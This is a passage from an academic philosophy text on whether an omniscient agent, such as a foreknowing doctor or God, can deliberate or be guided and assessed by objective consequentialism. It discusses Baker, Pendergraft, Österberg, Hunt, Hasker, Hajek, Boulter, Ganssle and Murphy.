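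Baker makes another revision, replacing knowledge with certainty, because ordinary knowledge leaves some room for error. An author may know from experience that he will not finish a paper without a deadline. He should still think about whether to finish it, since this time thinking about it might give him the resolve he needs. An omniscient agent would be certain of everything it knew, because it would know that any evidence against its beliefs was misleading. Tiny doubts would also add up. If the agent gave each of 10,000 independent truths a probability of 0.999, it would give their conjunction a probability of less than one in 20,000, and could hardly claim to know that they were all true.

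Pendergraft rejects premise 1 even for certain knowledge. He distinguishes settling what one will do, as a matter of fact, from settling what to do. Usually we settle both at once, but he thinks we can settle one without the other. In his example, Gavin is one of many plaintiffs in a lawsuit, each offered a confidential settlement. Everyone before Gavin has accepted, so he correctly concludes that he will too, and Pendergraft counts this as knowledge. When Gavin then sees the terms, nothing seems to prevent him from weighing them. In another version, Gavin knows the terms, and his wife, who knows him very well, tells him that he will accept.

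One could object that Gavin only feels sure, and would lose his knowledge as soon as he began to think seriously about refusing. Pendergraft answers that people are also often wrong about what they will do after they have made a decision, so there is no reason to single out predictions made before one. In his view, people cannot deliberate about an option if they don't know it exists, know it is impossible, or know that their deliberation will have no effect. He does not count certainty about one's own act among these barriers, and he does not see how stronger evidence for a prediction could turn it into one.

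The examples are persuasive for knowledge but less so for certainty. If the terms turned out to be insulting, Gavin would presumably stop believing that he was going to accept. His weighing has a purpose because it might still change his prediction. Someone who is completely certain has ruled this out. Pendergraft also recognises that his cases depend on the agent having to wait for a relevant fact, which is impossible for God as traditionally conceived. The doctor is like God in this respect, since she already knows what all the drugs will do and which one she will give.

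### From "she will" to "she must"

The strongest support so far for Baker's premise 1 is the feeling that deliberation would be pointless for someone certain of the result. Baker admits that fatalism may have corrupted this feeling. He quotes a challenge from Hunt's 1997 paper: if the fact that an act will happen does not make it inevitable, why must a rational agent who believes it will happen regard it as inevitable? Baker answers with a proof that the step from "will" to "must" is correct for a perfectly rational omniscient agent, though not for us.

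Let *p* be the proposition that the doctor gives John drug B, and ¬*p* the proposition that she does something else, such as giving him A or C. Bel(*p*) means that she believes *p*, and Dec(*p*) that she decides on *p*. The symbol □₀ marks what is inevitable for her, that is, what is true in every course of events she can bring about from the moment she opens the medicine cabinet.

| Step | In symbols | What it means for the doctor |
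|---|---|---|
| i | p → Dec(p) | If she gives B, she decides to give B. |
| ii | p → Bel(p) | If she gives B, she already believes that she will. |
| iii | Bel(p → Dec(p)) | She believes that if she gives B, she decides to. |
| iv | Bel(p) → □₀Bel(p) | If she believes that she will give B, she can do nothing to lose that belief. |
| v | Bel(p → Dec(p)) → □₀Bel(p → Dec(p)) | She can do nothing to lose the belief in step iii either. |
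| vi | □₀((Bel(p) & Bel(p → Dec(p))) → ¬Dec(¬p)) | Whatever she does, she will not decide on another drug while she holds both beliefs. |
| vii | p → □₀¬Dec(¬p) | If she gives B, it is not in her power to decide on another drug. |
| viii | (p & □₀¬Dec(¬p)) → □₀p | If she gives B and cannot decide on another drug, giving B is inevitable for her. |
| ix | p → □₀p | If she gives B, giving B is inevitable for her. |

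Step i is true because giving B is an intentional act, and steps ii and iii are true because she is omniscient. Step vii follows from steps ii to vi by a standard rule of modal logic: if P is inevitable, and it is inevitable that P implies Q, then Q is inevitable. Step ix follows from steps vii and viii. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an earlier step.

Baker gives two reasons for step iv. First, an ordinary doctor who expects to give B can look at the evidence again and change her mind, but it is never rational to revise a certainty. Second, people cannot believe things at will, so a belief is under someone's control only if it came from a decision, and the foreknowing doctor's belief that she will give B did not. David Faraci objected that the doctor might foresee her own deliberation. Once she had deliberated, her belief would rest on that deliberation,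 and she could then revise it. Baker answers that she would always have other conclusive evidence, including the laws of nature, her present psychological state and the later effects of her giving B.

Ockhamists, who think that God's past beliefs are soft facts, can also resist step iv by saying that if the doctor were to give C, she would have believed all along that she was going to give C. She doesn't need the power to change a belief she has, only the power to do something such that she would have had a different one. Baker grants that there may be other possible worlds in which she is free to give C and foresees that she will, but he claims that once she believes she will give B, it is too late. Ockhamists deny this, so Baker's answer to the charge of fatalism depends on the same dispute as Kapitan's argument.

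The strength of the Ockhamist reply depends on how the agent foresees its acts. The reply is most plausible for a God whose beliefs about the future depend directly on future events. It is much less plausible if the doctor's belief comes from a brain scan she had yesterday, because her giving C today could hardly make it the case that the scan had shown something else. If she worked out her act from the laws of nature and the present state of the world, the reply does not address the threat to her alternatives, which would then come from determinism. Those facts would imply that she will give B even if nobody knew it.

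Step vi seems plausible, since it would be incoherent to be certain of giving B while deciding to give C. One could object that a perfectly rational agent could be incoherent, even though it never will be. According to Baker, people cannot simply choose to be incoherent. They become incoherent through bias, panic or wishful thinking, and a perfectly rational agent has none of these weaknesses.

But this defence may also exclude agents whom consequentialism does guide. A doctor could be certain that B is best and never act against her judgement, yet have no idea what she will do until she decides. Choosing C would be incoherent, and she too lacks the weaknesses that would let her be incoherent. By Baker's standard she cannot choose C either, yet she is the clearest example of someone whom consequentialism guides. Baker could reply that this doctor's judgement that B is best explains her choice,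 while a mere prediction that she will give B does not. The difference is real, but the foreseeing doctor also knows that B is best, and nothing in the nine steps prevents that knowledge from explaining what she does.

Step viii seems safe. If the doctor cannot choose a drug other than B, she could give one only by luck, and if she in fact gives B, no such luck occurs.

Step i assumes that the doctor decides to give B, so even if every step is true, the derivation shows at most that she could not have decided on anything else. To reach premise 1, we must add that nobody can rationally deliberate about what they know to be inevitable. Kapitan and Pendergraft would both accept something like this, but it applies to deliberation, which is weighing alternatives, rather than to decision.

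An example from Hunt suggests that deciding can still have a point. A man knows that Dr X controls his brain and is about to press a switch that will make him give generously to Amnesty International. He might still form the intention to give, because he wants to take part in a worthy cause intentionally. Amnesty will get the money whatever he decides, but his decision affects whether the gift expresses his own purpose.

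There seems to be no published reply to Baker's derivation. Work on foreknowledge in decision theory often addresses other questions. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge*, for instance, argues that agents who foreknow the consequences of their choices raise no new problem for causal decision theory.

### Foreseeing one's own deliberation

Österberg claims that an agent who knows what it will do will not deliberate about it while it has this knowledge. In this respect his argument is less ambitious than Baker's, which holds that such an agent cannot deliberate. In his 1998 paper he blamed actualism, which ties present duties to later acts. Erik Carlson replied that actualism is compatible with a morality that guides action, even though an ideal agent would foresee its own future acts.

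Baker reports Carlson's point that someone can believe, on non-deliberative evidence, that she will do something, and also believe that her own deliberation will cause her to do it. Suppose an oracle shows the doctor a film of this morning, in which she compares the three drugs, sees that B is the only cure and reaches for it. The film gives her no reason to skip the comparison, because she foresees reaching for B as a result of comparing the drugs, not regardless of whether she compares them. Baker accepts that the two beliefs are compatible. He objects that she would have to deliberate already knowing what she would conclude, and he does not see how that could be rational.

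Whether consequentialism guides the doctor in the film depends on what guidance is. If a theory guides an agent when its verdict explains what she does, then consequentialism guides the doctor, even though she has seen the film. If the agent must also be unsure what to do until she applies the theory, it does not guide her. Österberg needs this more demanding sense. It is natural for Jill, who turns to a theory because she is unsure, but it makes it trivially true that a theory cannot guide someone who is never unsure. It does not follow that foreknowledge prevents the theory from having any influence on what the agent does, which is the more interesting claim.

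Österberg considers an agent whose foreknowledge comes from its own decisions. At the first moment of choice, the agent might survey every possible sequence of acts for the rest of its life, pick the best one and resolve to carry it out. It would then know what it was going to do because it had decided to do it. Österberg answers that the decision would not be enough to give the agent this knowledge, because it would also have to know that it would still be a consequentialist when the time came. If it knows that, and also knows which act is best, that it can perform this act and that it is not weak-willed, it can predict what it will do without relying on the decision.

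This may show that the agent has another way of knowing its future acts, but not that consequentialism failed to guide it. The theory guided the choice of the plan, and the plan covers everything the agent will do. Österberg thinks that a theory that could guide an agent only once in its life would not deserve to be called action-guiding, but this one choice settles the agent's entire life, so it is more than a small exception.

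Baker also objects that agents who make all their plans before becoming omniscient decide in ignorance of something, so we have no special reason to trust their decisions. This is a good point against Smith, whose theory defines reasons in terms of what a fully informed agent would choose, but it matters less for the doctor. If she knows what every drug would do to every patient when she makes her plan, she lacks only knowledge of her own choices, which she gains by making the plan. The planning reply does not cover an agent that foresaw its acts before it ever made a choice, or a God who had no first moment of choice. For God, one would have to rely instead on Hunt's claim that an intention can depend on reasons without ever having been formed.

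Options can also tie. If B comes as a tablet and a syrup that are equally good, a consequentialist doctor cannot work out from her theory which one she will give. Österberg says that she does not choose between them but merely picks, as a randomising device might. Whether or not this counts as choosing, consequentialism does not need to guide her here, since it makes no moral difference which she gives.

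### Setting the knowledge aside

Perhaps the doctor could keep her foreknowledge but leave it out of her reasoning. Baker calls this bracketing, and people do it in ordinary life. A teacher who knows which music her students like ignores it when she marks their essays, because musical taste has nothing to do with an essay's quality. Baker thinks Smith has no comparable reason to let the ideal agent ignore anything. An archer can sensibly aim to one side to allow for the wind, but not if the bull's-eye is defined as wherever his arrow would land if he shot perfectly straight. Similarly, if the right choice is defined as the one that full information and perfect reasoning would produce, nobody can justify leaving information out on the ground that this helps the agent find it.

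Consequentialists do not have this problem. They say that B is right because it will cure John, and B's ability to cure him does not depend on whether the doctor will prescribe it. Her knowledge of what she will prescribe is irrelevant to which drug is best, so she has the same reason to ignore it as the teacher has to ignore musical taste. Baker allows that theories that explain morality, but not reasons in general, might answer him in this way.

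Österberg considers related cases in which the agent has forgotten its foreknowledge or does not have it in mind when choosing. He thinks such cases are a poor defence of consequentialism, because it is no comfort that the theory would guide us if we knew everything morally relevant and also had partial amnesia. This seems fair about forgetting, but bracketing is different, because a teacher who sets aside what she knows about her students has not forgotten it. It is less clear whether the doctor would be deliberating when she set her certainty aside, or just rehearsing the reasons for something she regarded as already settled. Taylor's governor is still a troubling case here, and neither Baker nor his critics have a test that distinguishes deliberating from rehearsing.

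### Whether the agent needs to deliberate

Pendergraft argues that God never needs to deliberate. We weigh options because we are unsure which is best. A being that always knows which is best has nothing to find out, so it is a mistake to describe it as weighing them.

Pendergraft is answering David Basinger, who thought most believers would find such a God hard to accept. Basinger contrasted a father who gives his son a glass of water without a second thought with one who seriously considers the request, and said most theists think God responds to prayer like the second. Pendergraft thinks the first father is the better model for a being with perfect knowledge. Basinger also feared that God would not be free, because two options would never seem equally good to him. Pendergraft replies with the example of Silas, who is choosing between coffee and water. If Silas likes them equally, his choice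 of coffee is free on Basinger's view. If he comes to like coffee very slightly more, the same choice is no longer free, though his abilities haven't changed and nobody is forcing him. It is hard to believe that so small a change could have this effect.

Baker's premise 2 requires only that a perfectly rational agent be able to deliberate, not that it ever do so. He defends the premise by arguing that deliberation seems to be a rational capacity if anything is. One could object, following Peter Railton, that conscious reasoning is a kind of failsafe that corrects our unreflective responses when they go wrong, so an agent whose responses never went wrong would not need it. One could also say that the agent keeps the capacity to deliberate even though its foreknowledge prevents it from deliberating, much as a pianist with a broken wrist keeps her skill.

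Baker argues only that Smith cannot use these replies, because Smith's theory requires either that the ideal agent's desires have survived its own critical reflection or that its rationality be secure enough to correct any irrational desire it might acquire. A consequentialist who merely wants to judge an all-knowing agent is not committed to either requirement. She can grant that such an agent never deliberates but deny that this makes it less rational or less of an agent. Her reply leaves open whether the agent could still act for reasons.

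Baker's argument is therefore more damaging to Smith than to consequentialism. Baker makes a serious case that an agent with certain, non-deliberative knowledge of its acts cannot rationally weigh the alternatives, though the case depends on step iv. Baker does not show that the agent cannot decide, and an agent that already knows which option is best may lose nothing by being unable to weigh the alternatives.

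### Duties and virtues too

If Baker's argument fully works, however, nobody can use a moral theory to decide what they already know they will do. None of its nine steps refers to outcomes, and *p* can stand for any intentional act. If the doctor has always known that she will tell John the truth about his drugs, she cannot decide whether to tell him by using the rule "do not lie" or by asking what an honest or compassionate doctor would do. Her foreknowledge would keep duties, virtues and self-interest from guiding her decision, as well as consequentialism. She also could not deliberate about everyday choices she foresaw, such as what to eat for lunch.

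A compassionate person often helps without deliberating, and a person who cares about outcomes can act on that concern in the same way, as the doctor does when she reaches for the only drug that will cure John. Acting without deliberation therefore does not make virtue an exception.

Österberg nevertheless regards the difficulty as a problem for consequentialism in particular. On his account, everyday morality makes rightness depend on features an agent can recognise at the time, such as whether what she is about to say is a lie. Ordinary people can follow it without foreknowledge, but the form of consequentialism he discusses could guide them only if they had knowledge that would stop them from deliberating.

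This may be a reason for people like Jill to prefer everyday morality to objective consequentialism, although Jill could also use expected values, which do not require her to know the future. It does not apply to an agent that already has full foreknowledge. Such an agent knows what it will do whichever moral theory it accepts, and if this knowledge prevents it from deliberating about outcomes, it also prevents it from deliberating about lies and promises. Someone who wants to exempt the agent from consequentialism but still judge it by its duties or character needs a reason specific to outcomes, and the agent's foreknowledge of its own acts does not provide one.

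## Knowing what will happen and knowing what each option would bring

The second doctor has both foreknowledge and conditional knowledge of what each drug would do. In Premise 2, the agent's foreknowledge is the only basis for concluding that it has no uncertainty. That conclusion follows only if an agent with foreknowledge must also have conditional knowledge.

Suppose the doctor loses her conditional knowledge. She can still write 100 next to B in the table of drug values, because she foresees John's recovery. But she cannot fill in the rows for A and C, because she does not give him those drugs in the future she foresees. So she cannot tell whether B is the right drug, since that depends on what A and C would have done.

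She may be able to infer some of the missing values. If she foresees that another patient will take a tablet from the same bottle of C on Friday and die, she can reasonably conclude that C would have killed John. But that conclusion also depends on the tablets being alike and on John's body reacting the way the other patient's will. If a nurse is going to throw the bottle away unopened, the future may contain no evidence of what C would have done.

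### Can foreknowledge help anyone choose?

Many believers think that simple foreknowledge, which covers only the actual future, helps God to govern the world. In Hasker's example, if God foresees that King Saul will disobey and prove unfit to rule, God can prepare for David to succeed him, perhaps by arranging David's victory over Goliath. The open theists Hasker and John Sanders argue that simple foreknowledge would not help God with this or any other decision. Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, points out that if such knowledge would be useless to God, open theism loses little by denying that he has it.

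Sanders (1997), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Offers No More Providential Control*, distinguished two versions of simple foreknowledge. In the complete version, God sees the whole future at once. In the incremental version, God sees one stretch of it, decides how to respond, and then sees the next stretch. These steps are ordered by explanation rather than time, so a step comes before whatever it helps to explain. Sanders thought the complete version left God no room to act, and the incremental version gave God no more control than waiting for events to happen would.

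Hasker argues against the complete version. If God makes a decision because of what he foresees, his foreknowledge explains the decision. But if that foreknowledge includes the decision, the decision must also explain the foreknowledge, because God foresees the decision only because he makes it. Each would have to explain the other, which is impossible. Similarly, the doctor's foreknowledge that John will recover on B cannot be her reason for choosing B, since he will recover on it only because she chooses it.

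In *The Providential Advantage of Divine Foreknowledge*, Hunt (2009) agrees that God cannot base an act on foreknowledge of that same act, but sees no reason why God could not base it on foreknowledge of something else. In his example, Satan challenges God to rock-paper-scissors. Satan worries about God's quick reactions, so he asks God to choose first, silently, and to reveal the choice only after Satan has declared his own. God foresees that Satan will freely declare rock, so he chooses paper and wins. Satan's later choice explains God's earlier one. Without foreknowledge, God would win about one round in three.

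Hunt also argues that Sanders's description of the incremental version makes it useless. Sanders compares the future to a tape that God plays, stopping now and then to record his own actions. But Sanders only lets God play it forwards, so God reaches his own turn before seeing Satan's and has to guess. To follow the order of explanation, God would have to wind the tape forward to Satan's declaration and then rewind to his own turn.

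Hunt's example seems to work, but God is using more than foreknowledge. He also has to know that Satan would still declare rock if God chose paper, and that paper would then win. The rules of the game guarantee that paper beats rock, and Hunt provides the other conditional truth by stipulating that God's choice does nothing to explain Satan's.

The doctor could use foreknowledge in the same way. Suppose nobody can tell B from C today, but tomorrow a laboratory will report that B is the cure. If she foresees the report, she can act on it today, because her prescription does not change what is in the bottles. John's recovery is different, because it depends on what she prescribes. Foreknowledge can therefore inform a choice by revealing circumstances that the choice does not affect, but consequentialism compares the outcomes that the choice does affect.

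In real cases, it may be hard to find circumstances that a choice does not affect. Hasker (2024), in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?*, discusses the 1940 evacuation of Allied troops from Dunkirk, when many people thought that God had sent calm weather and fog to help the troops. If God did this because he foresaw that the Germans would encircle them, the encirclement would be partly a result of God's response to it, because the weather beforehand would have affected how both armies moved. To avoid this problem, Hunt suggested that God could instead have spoiled a delivery of sausages and given the German airmen food poisoning. Hasker replies that even rotting sausages release gas and heat, and nobody can guarantee that these would never affect the troops at Dunkirk.

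Hunt answers that God needs to know only that there will be an encirclement, not every detail of it. Hasker responds that an event could not have occurred without exactly the causes it had, so God would still be relying on an event that depended on his decision. But Hasker admits that this principle is controversial, and it seems too strict as a test of what can inform a choice. If the doctor gave John another drug, tomorrow's laboratory report might reach her a second later and count as a different event, but it would still name B.

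Hasker's main objection in the later paper does not rely on the principle. Dean Zimmerman, an open theist who nevertheless defended the usefulness of simple foreknowledge, had proposed that God consults only part of it when he decides. For instance, God might look ahead to how Adam will respond to temptation before settling how to test Eve at the same moment elsewhere in the garden. Hasker compares this to a child peeking between her fingers in hide-and-seek. He argues that God's foreknowledge of the rest of the future exists even if God doesn't look at it, so the future is already settled, including what God will do about Eve, and God has no options left.

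This objection is less convincing than the argument about order, because "already" may refer only to time. If God's decision partly settles the future, the future is not settled prior to that decision in the order of explanation. Hasker would have to show that a choice cannot be open once there is a fact about how it will go, which is close to the step from "will" to "must" in Baker's proof.

Hunt accepts that his defence has a limit. Suppose God coaches Job in a game against Satan. God foresees that Satan will declare rock and advises Job to declare paper, but Job may misunderstand or ignore the advice. To know whether the advice would work, God would have to know what Job would do if he received it.

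### Middle knowledge

Middle knowledge is knowledge of what every possible free creature would do in any circumstances it might face. The view that God has such knowledge is called Molinism, after the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina. On this view, God has the knowledge before he decides what to create, so he can use it to decide. If Job would accept gentle advice but resent an order, God knows this and can advise him gently. A doctor with middle knowledge would know whether John would swallow drug B or hide it under his tongue.

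Alexander Pruss tried to get similar results from simple foreknowledge. In the Gospels, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him, and Peter later does. If God tells Peter this because he foresees the denial, the prophecy may also help cause the denial, which would make the explanation circular. Hasker reports that Pruss avoids the circle with the principle that differences a person cannot detect do not affect his choices. If Peter has forgotten the prophecy by the time someone questions him in the courtyard, his situation seems the same to him as it would have without the prophecy. Since he does deny Jesus, God can infer that he would have done so even if Jesus had said nothing.

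This is an inference from what will happen to what would have happened, and like the one about the patient who takes C on Friday, it needs an additional principle. Hasker doubts Pruss's principle because a person's decisions may well be affected by undetectable differences in the state of their brain. He also thinks the circularity remains, because God foresees a particular denial with a particular history, and that history includes the prophecy.

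The main objection to middle knowledge is that nothing makes its supposed truths true. Molinists hold that creatures have libertarian freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence*, a decision is free in this sense only if no independent conditions, together with the laws of nature, make it certain. Job's character and situation may make him likely to accept God's advice, but they cannot guarantee it. If God never offers the advice, Job never decides whether to accept it, so there is no decision to make it true that he would have accepted.

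Molinists can answer that truths about the future raise a similar problem. Many people think "this coin will land heads" can be true now, even though nothing yet guarantees it. "Would" is also the past tense of "will", so perhaps a conditional is a prediction that starts from something that did not happen. Hajek takes this analogy seriously but thinks it fails. When someone tosses the coin, how it lands settles whether the prediction was true. If nobody ever tosses it, there is no such event, so anyone who thinks it would have landed heads must accept this as a basic fact that no other facts explain. There would have to be such facts about every act that nobody performs, and more about how those facts might have been different.

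Several philosophers have accepted facts of this kind. Hajek names John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss and H. Orri Stefánsson, among others, and applies the view to any supposition, not only to free choices. On their view, there may be a truth about which side an untossed coin would have landed on, but naming the side sounds ridiculous because nobody could know it. An omniscient agent knows the side if they are right, but not if Hajek is right. The agent is still omniscient in that case, because there is no truth about which side it would have been.

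### Acts that nobody performs

Hajek argues that this dispute affects the definition of objective consequentialism. In his example, you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Under the usual statement of the theory, we compare the consequences of the two acts. But you did not go to the pub, so going there has no consequences. Only helping her has any, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst.

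On a charitable reading, objective consequentialism instead compares the consequences each act would have if you performed it. Hajek argues that this version assumes far too many facts. Going to the pub, like the drive to work in the debate about cluelessness, would change which children people had, so the total value of its consequences would depend on countless chance events. He finds a truth about how all these events would have turned out no more plausible than a truth about how an untossed coin would have landed. Robert Stalnaker holds that claims about what would have happened in such cases are indeterminate rather than false. This doesn't help the consequentialist, who would then have to say that it is usually indeterminate which of two acts is better.

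Determinism does not solve the problem. It implies that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world fix everything that follows, but "you go to the pub" does not describe a complete state of the world. You might have arrived 17 milliseconds after a given second or 18, and the difference could affect who was born later. If we specify the arrival more precisely, it is no longer something you can choose. Even if God told you that arriving at 17 milliseconds would lead to a golden age and at 18 to a series of tyrants, you could not time your steps well enough to use the information. Hajek calls this the problem of clumsiness. It is worse than the problem of cluelessness because more knowledge would not solve it.

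Clumsiness is not a difficulty for God, who could presumably arrive at any millisecond he chose. But Hajek has another argument that does not depend on clumsiness. Under determinism, you could have gone to the pub only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, and there may be many ways they could have differed, with different results. Hilary Greaves assumes that a sufficiently precise description of an act fixes which course of history would follow. One could defend this assumption by holding fixed everything the act does not affect. We do this when a coin lands heads and we say that someone who declined to bet on heads would have won. Hajek answers that acts affect almost everything, if only through tiny disturbances that spread at the speed of light.

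The argument is most persuasive about the distant future. John would die if the second doctor gave him drug C, whether she handed it to him at 9.03 or 9.04. Hajek grants that rough, short-term claims like this are common sense, but he thinks even most of these are false, because there is always some chance that things would go differently. Looking only at the short term also doesn't help in his case of a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads would kill billions of people and tails would do nothing. It is neither true that billions would die if he did this nor true that they would all survive. Connecting the device would obviously be wrong, but a theory based only on what would happen cannot properly explain why.

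Hajek proposes replacing conditional truths with chances and ranking acts by the kind of average that Howard-Snyder describes. He uses the chance, at the time of choice, of each consequence given the act. The coin has a half chance of landing heads given that the psychopath connects the device, even if he never connects it. Chances are also much less sensitive than outcomes to the exact details of an act. Delaying your arrival at the pub by a millisecond might change who is born, but it hardly changes the chance that someone will give birth to a tyrant.

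### Consequences that do not exist yet

Stephen Boulter's *Can Consequences Be Right-Makers?* (2017) raises a different problem, which affects even acts that people do perform. A right act is right when someone performs it, and consequentialists say that its relation to its consequences makes it right. But a real relation requires both of the things it relates to exist at the same time. Tim can be taller than Tom, for example, only while both exist. Most of an act's consequences do not exist until the act is over, so they cannot make it right.

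Boulter considers several replies. The first is that rightness depends on the consequences the agent expects, or on the act's power to bring certain consequences about. He answers that expectations and powers are not consequences, so a theory based on them is consequentialist only in name. The second is that an act might become right later, when its consequences occur. But the act would then have to change after it had ceased to exist, and it could be right one year and wrong the next. Consequentialists could also adopt eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real. Boulter thinks this threatens to make deliberation pointless, since the act someone is considering would already exist in the future.

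The requirement that both things exist at once may be too strong. A lecture given on Monday is the first of three only because two more will follow. The later lectures do not change the first one, and rightness might depend on later events in the same way. Boulter would probably say that the lecture isn't the first of three until the others take place, just as he denies that anyone is now a great-great-great-grandfather because of descendants who have never existed. But even if he is right, it may already be true on Monday that two more lectures will follow. A consequentialist could say that the doctor's act is right because it is true now that B will cure John.

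Boulter could ask what makes this true now, or object that a truth about a cure is no more a cure than a thought about a giraffe is a giraffe. Either reply would be awkward for anyone using his argument to show that an agent with full foreknowledge can't be judged by consequentialist standards. The agent cannot have foreknowledge unless there are already truths about what will happen, and if there are, consequentialists can appeal to them too, whether or not we call the resulting theory consequentialism.

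His objection to eternalism is also weak. A future act can exist at its own time and still result from the agent's deliberation, so eternalism does not imply that deliberating is pointless.

But eternalism would not solve Hajek's problem. If the doctor gives John drug B, John's recovery is part of the real future, but his death from drug C is not part of the past, present or future. Arthur Prior, whom Boulter mentions as a possible forerunner, came closer to this problem. Prior argued that none of the acts open to an agent has "total consequences", because the state of the world afterwards also depends on how other free agents choose. He insisted that this is more than a problem of calculation, because there is no total to calculate.

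### When the world is chancy

Now suppose that B has an objective chance of 0.9 of curing John and otherwise kills him, and that nothing in the world determines which it would do. A is still certain to bring relief, and C is still certain to kill him. Suppose also that Hajek is right about conditionals, so that if the doctor does not give B, there is no truth about whether it would have cured John. An omniscient doctor who is going to give A knows the following.

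| Drug | What she knows about it | Value, weighted by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | John gets relief | 80 |
| B | A 0.9 chance of a cure and a 0.1 chance of death | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −10 |
| C | John dies | −1000 |

A is the right drug, 90 points better than B, even though B would probably have cured him. She will never find out whether B would have cured him, because there is no fact about whether it would have.

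Jill's average was also −10 when she relied on a test that was 90 per cent accurate. But one of her drugs was certain to be the cure, and a better test could have identified it. The omniscient doctor already has all the information there is, and she still has to multiply values by chances. So averages are needed even when nothing is left to learn, contrary to what premise 1 suggests. Open theists describe God in much the same way. Hasker explains that, in their view, God bases his decisions on his knowledge of the entire past and present and all the probabilities of future events.

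If the Molinists or the philosophers Hajek criticises are right, there may be a truth about what B would do, despite the chances, and the omniscient doctor would know it. Under objective consequentialism, she should give John B if it would cure him, regardless of the 0.1 chance of death, and A if B would kill him. She would not need averages, but she would still be comparing the outcomes of her options.

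The case is harder if the doctor foresees that she will give B and that John will recover. Giving him B is a reckless gamble, and wrong, if we judge it by the chances at the time of choice. But she is certain that it will succeed. If we use the probabilities on her evidence, B therefore has a value of 100 and is right. The two methods usually agree for someone who knows the chances, because it is rational to match one's confidence in an outcome to its chance. David Lewis, who gave this principle its standard form, made an exception for people with information from the future, which the doctor has.

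If Hasker's argument about order is correct, she cannot defend herself by saying that she knew John would recover. That knowledge depended on her choosing B, so it could not have been her reason for choosing B. She could have used the knowledge only if she had known separately that B would cure him if she gave it, and in this version of the case there was no such truth to know before her choice. Her certainty makes the act look less reckless than it was. A doctor who always went by the chances would not face this problem, since she would give A and foresee giving it.

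All this assumes that the doctor is omniscient and therefore knows the chances. But an agent could have full foreknowledge without knowing the chances, since the argument requires it to know only what will happen. Such an agent might foresee every remaining hour of John's life but have no idea what drug C would have done to him. It would be as uncertain about C as Jill is, and premise 2 would be false of it.

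## Whether a being that needs no reasons can be judged by them

Suppose the agent also has conditional knowledge, so that it knows as much about drug C as the second doctor does. Premise 2 is then true of it, and the argument depends on premise 3, that such an agent needs no reasons in order to settle what it does. This could mean that the agent never has to deliberate, that it lacks the needs and interests that give people reasons, or that its will cannot go wrong, so there is no point in telling it what it ought to do. An agent could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The argument supports the strongest conclusion, that the agent's acts are neither right nor wrong by any consequentialist standard, only if fitting at least one of these descriptions means that an agent's acts cannot be assessed.

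### Acting for reasons without weighing them

The second doctor sees drug B on the shelf and reaches for it without deliberating. According to Pendergraft, God never needs to deliberate either. If acting for a reason required deliberating first, neither of them would act for reasons, and it would make no sense to ask whether their reasons were good.

Peter Railton and several other philosophers think this requirement leads to a regress, because deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. A patient might stop to compare two treatments because they have different side effects. If he could do this for a reason only after deliberating about whether to do it, that deliberation would require an earlier one, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating.

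Ganssle (2021), in *E. J. Lowe and Divine Causal Agency*, discusses Lowe's example of a woman who jumps aside because a slate is falling from a roof. "A slate was falling" fully answers the question of why she jumped, even though she had no time to compare jumping with standing still. Philosophers disagree about how such answers explain actions. Donald Davidson held that beliefs and desires cause actions, while Lowe thought that reasons guide people without causing them to act. Neither account requires the woman to have deliberated before she jumped.

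We also judge people for what they do without thinking. If a driver parks across a wheelchair ramp because he didn't think about who might need it, we blame him for not thinking. Deliberation matters even less under objective consequentialism, where whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. An agent that does not deliberate can therefore still act rightly or wrongly.

### Having nothing to gain

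In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book X, chapter 8), Aristotle asks which actions we could attribute to the gods. He thinks it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. They have no dangers to face bravely and no money to give away, and it would be tasteless to praise them for self-control, since they have no bad appetites. He concludes that their activity is contemplation.

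The virtues on Aristotle's list belong to a life that includes property, danger and temptation. His remark is a good reason not to judge gods by how well they keep contracts, but consequentialism needs only an agent whose acts make things better or worse for somebody. It doesn't apply to Aristotle's gods because they have no dealings with anyone. Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, points out that Aristotle's God did not create the world, and that Aristotle found it absurd to suppose that God even thinks about limited beings. The second doctor does have dealings with John, and drug C would kill him even if she were immortal and wanted nothing for herself.

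On Lowe's theory of reasons, a good action corresponds to a need in the way that a true belief corresponds to a fact. Needs depend on vulnerability, which is why a falling slate gives us a reason to move and a falling snowflake does not. God is not vulnerable to anything, so on this theory he seems to have no reasons to act. Ganssle therefore grounds God's reasons in purposes instead of needs. In Exodus, God parts the Red Sea because he intends to free the Israelites and show the Egyptians his glory, and because the Egyptian army is closing in. If the Israelites had already reached the promised land, he might have had no reason to part it.

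One could object that God cannot have purposes without desires, and that to desire something is to lack it. Ganssle answers that only some desires come from a lack, and that God can have desires that come instead from ends he has rationally chosen. Eating makes hunger go away for a while, but someone whose purpose is to be generous still has that purpose while she is being generous.

Most of the needs in Ganssle's examples are the agent's own, but the Israelites needed to escape, and John needs drug B. Consequentialists will say that such needs are reasons for anyone who can meet them, whatever that person's purposes. Ganssle also allows that God may have chosen his purposes for good reasons. Those reasons cannot all come from the purposes themselves, so some might come from the good of the creatures God was going to make. Murphy agrees that the good of creatures gives God reasons, but denies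 that it ever requires God to act.

### Reasons that do not require anything

Murphy's view depends on the difference between requiring and justifying reasons. If you have a requiring reason to do something, you should do it unless you have a reason not to. A justifying reason makes an act reasonable, but you can pass it over without needing any reason to do so. The view from a hill justifies climbing it on a free afternoon, for example, but you don't need an excuse for staying at home. Murphy argues that the good of creatures gives God justifying reasons only. The main steps are:

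1. There are truths about what God would best do, morally speaking, only if God has decisive reasons of a moral kind.
2. Reasons of this kind must be requiring reasons to promote the well-being of rational creatures and prevent setbacks to it.
3. Any requiring reason to look after someone else's good needs an explanation, and every plausible explanation relies on something that God lacks.
4. So there are almost certainly no truths about what God would best do, morally speaking.

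Step 1 rests on moral rationalism, the view that an act is morally required only if the agent has decisive reasons to do it. Murphy supports step 3 by going through the main traditions in moral philosophy.

| Tradition | Why people have reason to look after others | Why this does not apply to God |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | They are vulnerable and depend on one another. | God is neither vulnerable nor dependent. |
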